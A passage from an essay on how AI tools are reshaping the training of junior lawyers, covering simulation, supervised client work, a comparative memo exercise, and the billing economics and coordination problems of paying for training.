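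A serious counter-argument is that juniors could learn in other ways. AI simulations could take a junior through hundreds of negotiations in a fraction of the usual time. Firms could deliberately pair juniors with seniors instead of leaving them to learn on their own, and AI could set exercises and compare juniors' drafts with experts' work.

They reply that people learn differently when a client's money or freedom is at stake. They point out that although pilots train extensively in simulators, no airline would let them fly alone until they had also worked as co-pilots.

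The comparison with pilots is a good one, but it also supports simulators. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators because nobody wants a beginner to learn how to handle one with passengers on board. High stakes can also make juniors so cautious that they copy last year's contract and never find out how an alternative would have worked. A simulator is probably a better place for juniors to make mistakes, though they would probably learn more about how much those mistakes matter from real work.

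Roberts and Wilkins see faults in the old apprenticeship. Wilkins often points out that nobody has shown that reading documents at 3 a.m. in a windowless Arizona warehouse is a good way to learn which ones are confidential between lawyer and client. They add that partners want the work done quickly and so may not share the best learning opportunities fairly. Roberts and Wilkins ask what mixture of simulation, mentoring, real work and AI feedback would produce enough experts, and say the profession hasn't seriously faced the question.

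### Meeting clients sooner

Firms could move juniors past the routine work instead of recreating it. Simmons & Simmons' *Legal talent 2.0*, an article the international law firm published on 4 September 2026, suggests that juniors may learn more by taking part in complex work under guidance. Experienced lawyers would explain what they decided and why. The firm compares this with surgery, where trainees learn through active teaching, supervised practice and gradually increasing responsibility.

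For example, a second-year lawyer might join a call with a client who wants to end a supply contract. Before the call, the partner asks the junior to predict what the client will care about most. Afterwards, she explains why she advised the client to wait a month. The junior practises judgment directly and learns things about clients that memos don't usually contain.

But a junior who doesn't understand the termination clause won't learn much from the explanation. Surgeons also study anatomy first, and they practise basic skills such as stitching many times. Earlier client work therefore seems better as an addition to unaided research than as a replacement for it.

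This kind of coaching is also expensive. Simmons & Simmons admits that it takes time, and the lawyers who do it charge the most. Clients may also not want to pay for the junior on the call.

### A junior who says AI helped

Some juniors think AI has improved their training. *I thought AI would take my legal job* (Feng, 2026) describes Feng's first year as an associate at a Canadian firm that relies heavily on technology. New lawyers often get a small piece of a deal without the deal's history or enough knowledge to see why the piece matters. Feng used to assume that not understanding was a personal failing. Now Feng asks an approved AI tool what a term means or why someone might word a clause a certain way, checks the answer against authoritative sources, and takes a more focused question to a senior lawyer.

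This resembles the approach that worked best in the experiments, which was to ask AI for explanations and do the rest oneself. It also makes good use of a partner's ten free minutes. Feng argues that juniors ask questions more willingly when they feel less pressure to know everything already, and that the fear of never becoming good enough drives some young lawyers out of the profession.

One lawyer's account can't show how much AI has taught her or anyone else, and a firm built around technology may attract people who learn well with it. Feng also says experienced lawyers are right to worry about losing the repetition juniors used to get. While training to qualify, she saw Harvey produce analysis that looked so sophisticated that she "could not yet confidently assess it". Juniors are in a much better position if they notice when this happens.

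### One memo, written twice

The following exercise combines several of the proposals. I made it up as an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a training programme.

A partner gives a junior the earlier question about the ovens. The debt is seven years old, and the restaurant paid a small instalment three years ago. Can the company still sue?

| What the junior does | Time | Skills practised |
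|---|---|---|
| Researches the question and writes a two-page memo without AI | 3 hours | Research, analysis, drafting and reasoning |
| Gets a memo on the same question from an AI system and lists every difference | 30 minutes | Close reading |
| Traces each difference to the statute or a judgment and corrects the memo | 1 hour | Verification and research |
| Defends the result to a supervisor | 30 minutes | Reasoning and oral argument |

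Suppose both memos conclude that the company can sue because the instalment restarted the six-year period. They differ on two points. The junior wrote that the original period began on delivery, while the AI wrote that it began when payment fell due. The judgment shows that the AI is right. The AI also wrote that an instalment counts only if the debtor also confirms the debt in writing. The statute shows that either an instalment or a written confirmation is enough, so the junior is right on this point.

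The junior has now corrected one mistake of their own and caught one of the AI's. Both lessons depend on having written the first memo alone. If the junior had started from the AI's memo, they would have had no memo of their own to compare it with, and the requirement of written confirmation might well have looked plausible.

The supervisor has to catch anything both memos left out, because comparing them can't reveal it. She asks whose bank account the instalment came from, which neither memo mentions. A payment restarts the six years only if it comes from the debtor or someone acting for the debtor. If a cousin of the restaurant's owner paid out of kindness, the company may be too late after all.

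The oral defence also makes cheating harder. A junior who secretly had AI write the first memo will probably struggle to explain the memo's reasons for rejecting the other side's best argument. Legal Futures' *The AI competence test every junior solicitor should pass* (2026) proposes a similar check of whether a junior can explain an argument they produced with AI.

This order may not suit every purpose. Judging by the Minnesota trial, a junior who has to understand a new subject by tomorrow should probably begin with AI. But the exercise is meant to teach research, which that trial didn't measure.

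### How clients used to pay for training

The exercise takes five hours of the junior's time and perhaps 45 minutes of the supervisor's. Runyon (2026), in *How AI is hollowing out the legal profession's judgment pipeline*, cites a Thomson Reuters forecast that AI will save lawyers five hours a week. That is 240 hours over a year of 48 working weeks, so the forecast is probably also the source of the figure Tong gave. A junior would use all of the saved time by doing the exercise weekly, or a quarter of it by doing the exercise monthly.

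But saved time isn't the same as money to spend on training. Under hourly billing, the client often gets the saving. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a firm that charges S$300 for an hour of a junior's time and spends S$120 on pay and overheads:

| | Junior's hours | Client pays | Junior costs the firm | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo without AI | 10 | S$3,000 | S$1,200 | S$1,800 |
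| Memo with AI, billed by the hour | 2 | S$600 | S$240 | S$360 |
| Memo with AI, fixed fee of S$2,000 | 2 | S$2,000 | S$240 | S$1,760 |

In the first row, the client pays for ten hours of practice without thinking of it as training, and the S$1,800 also covers the partner's time for corrections. In the second row, the client saves S$2,400 and the junior loses eight hours of practice. If the firm gave the junior five hours for the exercise, it would spend S$600, more than it earned from the memo. With a fixed fee, the firm keeps most of the saving and can easily afford the exercise, but it could choose to keep the money instead.

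*AI & the Legal Profession*, Roberts and Wilkins's slides for the Harvard project, describes the traditional firm as one in which "juniors subsidise seniors". When AI does the juniors' work, that subsidy shrinks, and partners who want to train juniors have to start paying to do so.

Simmons & Simmons says this more openly than most firms. Its September article states that "not every aspect of professional development will be recoverable through client work", and that firms may have to treat some of it as a strategic investment, like research and development. The comparison is apt because both require spending money years before it brings in revenue. But the article doesn't say how much the firm will spend or how many hours its juniors will get.

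Pay and promotion will have to change as well. Five days later, Simmons & Simmons' *Beyond productivity* (2026) argued that hours billed and utilisation (the share of working time that a lawyer bills) are less suitable measures once AI shortens tasks. The firm had recently introduced a bonus for meaningful use of generative AI. If juniors can earn a bonus for using AI but not for practising without it, they will probably choose to use AI.

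### Who else could pay?

Clients could keep paying for training if they accepted fees that help cover it. In April, Menon asked in-house lawyers and law firms to discuss how to measure and share the value that AI creates. Clients have an interest in training juniors because they will want good lawyers in ten years. But any one client can let the others pay, and 65% of companies' legal departments are actively taking work back from law firms, according to the Harvard slides. Only 37% expect to spend more on outside lawyers, down from 58%.

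Juniors could pay by accepting lower salaries or a longer apprenticeship. This is reasonable in principle, because they benefit most from the training and take it with them when they leave. But it would favour people with family money, and a beginner can't easily tell a firm that trains well from one that only promises to. Lower pay would also be an odd remedy in Singapore, where the profession is trying to persuade young lawyers to stay.

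Public money is harder to justify for firms that advise banks. Profits at the 100 largest American firms have risen by about 54% since 2019, so they can afford to train their own juniors. The case is stronger for small firms and for lawyers who do criminal or legal aid work, whose clients could not cover the cost. In many countries, governments pay for much of the surgical training that law firms cite as a model.

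### Why one firm may train too little

Even a rich firm may not invest enough in training, because its lawyers can leave. Suppose extra training costs S$30,000 and, for five years, makes a junior worth S$10,000 a year more than they are paid. The firm gains S$20,000 if the junior stays all five years, but loses S$10,000 if they leave after two. The next employer then gets the other three years' benefit, worth S$30,000, without paying for the training.

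The training was worth more than it cost in both cases, but a firm that expects its juniors to leave won't offer it. Even those who stay will ask for a raise once other firms notice their skills, which further reduces the firm's return.

Roberts and Wilkins describe the result as a coordination failure. Firms "don't need to train lawyers. They need trained lawyers", and they are willing to hire them from a competitor, as companies' legal departments have done for years. Each firm saves money by letting AI do the junior work, but if they all do it, there will be no trained lawyers left to hire. Sales made the related point that cutting junior work may make a firm look more productive this year while it fails to develop its own people for the next ten.

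Firms have some reasons to train juniors anyway. Some of what a junior learns, such as how a particular client makes decisions, is worth little at other firms. Firms also want future partners they know well, and Simmons & Simmons expects good training to attract recruits. These reasons are strongest at firms whose lawyers tend to stay.

A rule that applied to every firm would reduce the problem, because no firm could undercut the others by training less. Singapore's compulsory practice training already works like this for beginners, and its checklist could include some memos written without AI. Similarly, all firms could pay a levy, and those that train qualified lawyers would get money back.

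Either scheme would need a way to tell good training from bad. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) criticises the two main regulators of lawyers in England and Wales for not yet offering a practical way to assess whether a lawyer oversees AI-assisted work effectively. If a regulator counted only hours or memos, a firm could collect its money by having juniors retype what the AI wrote.
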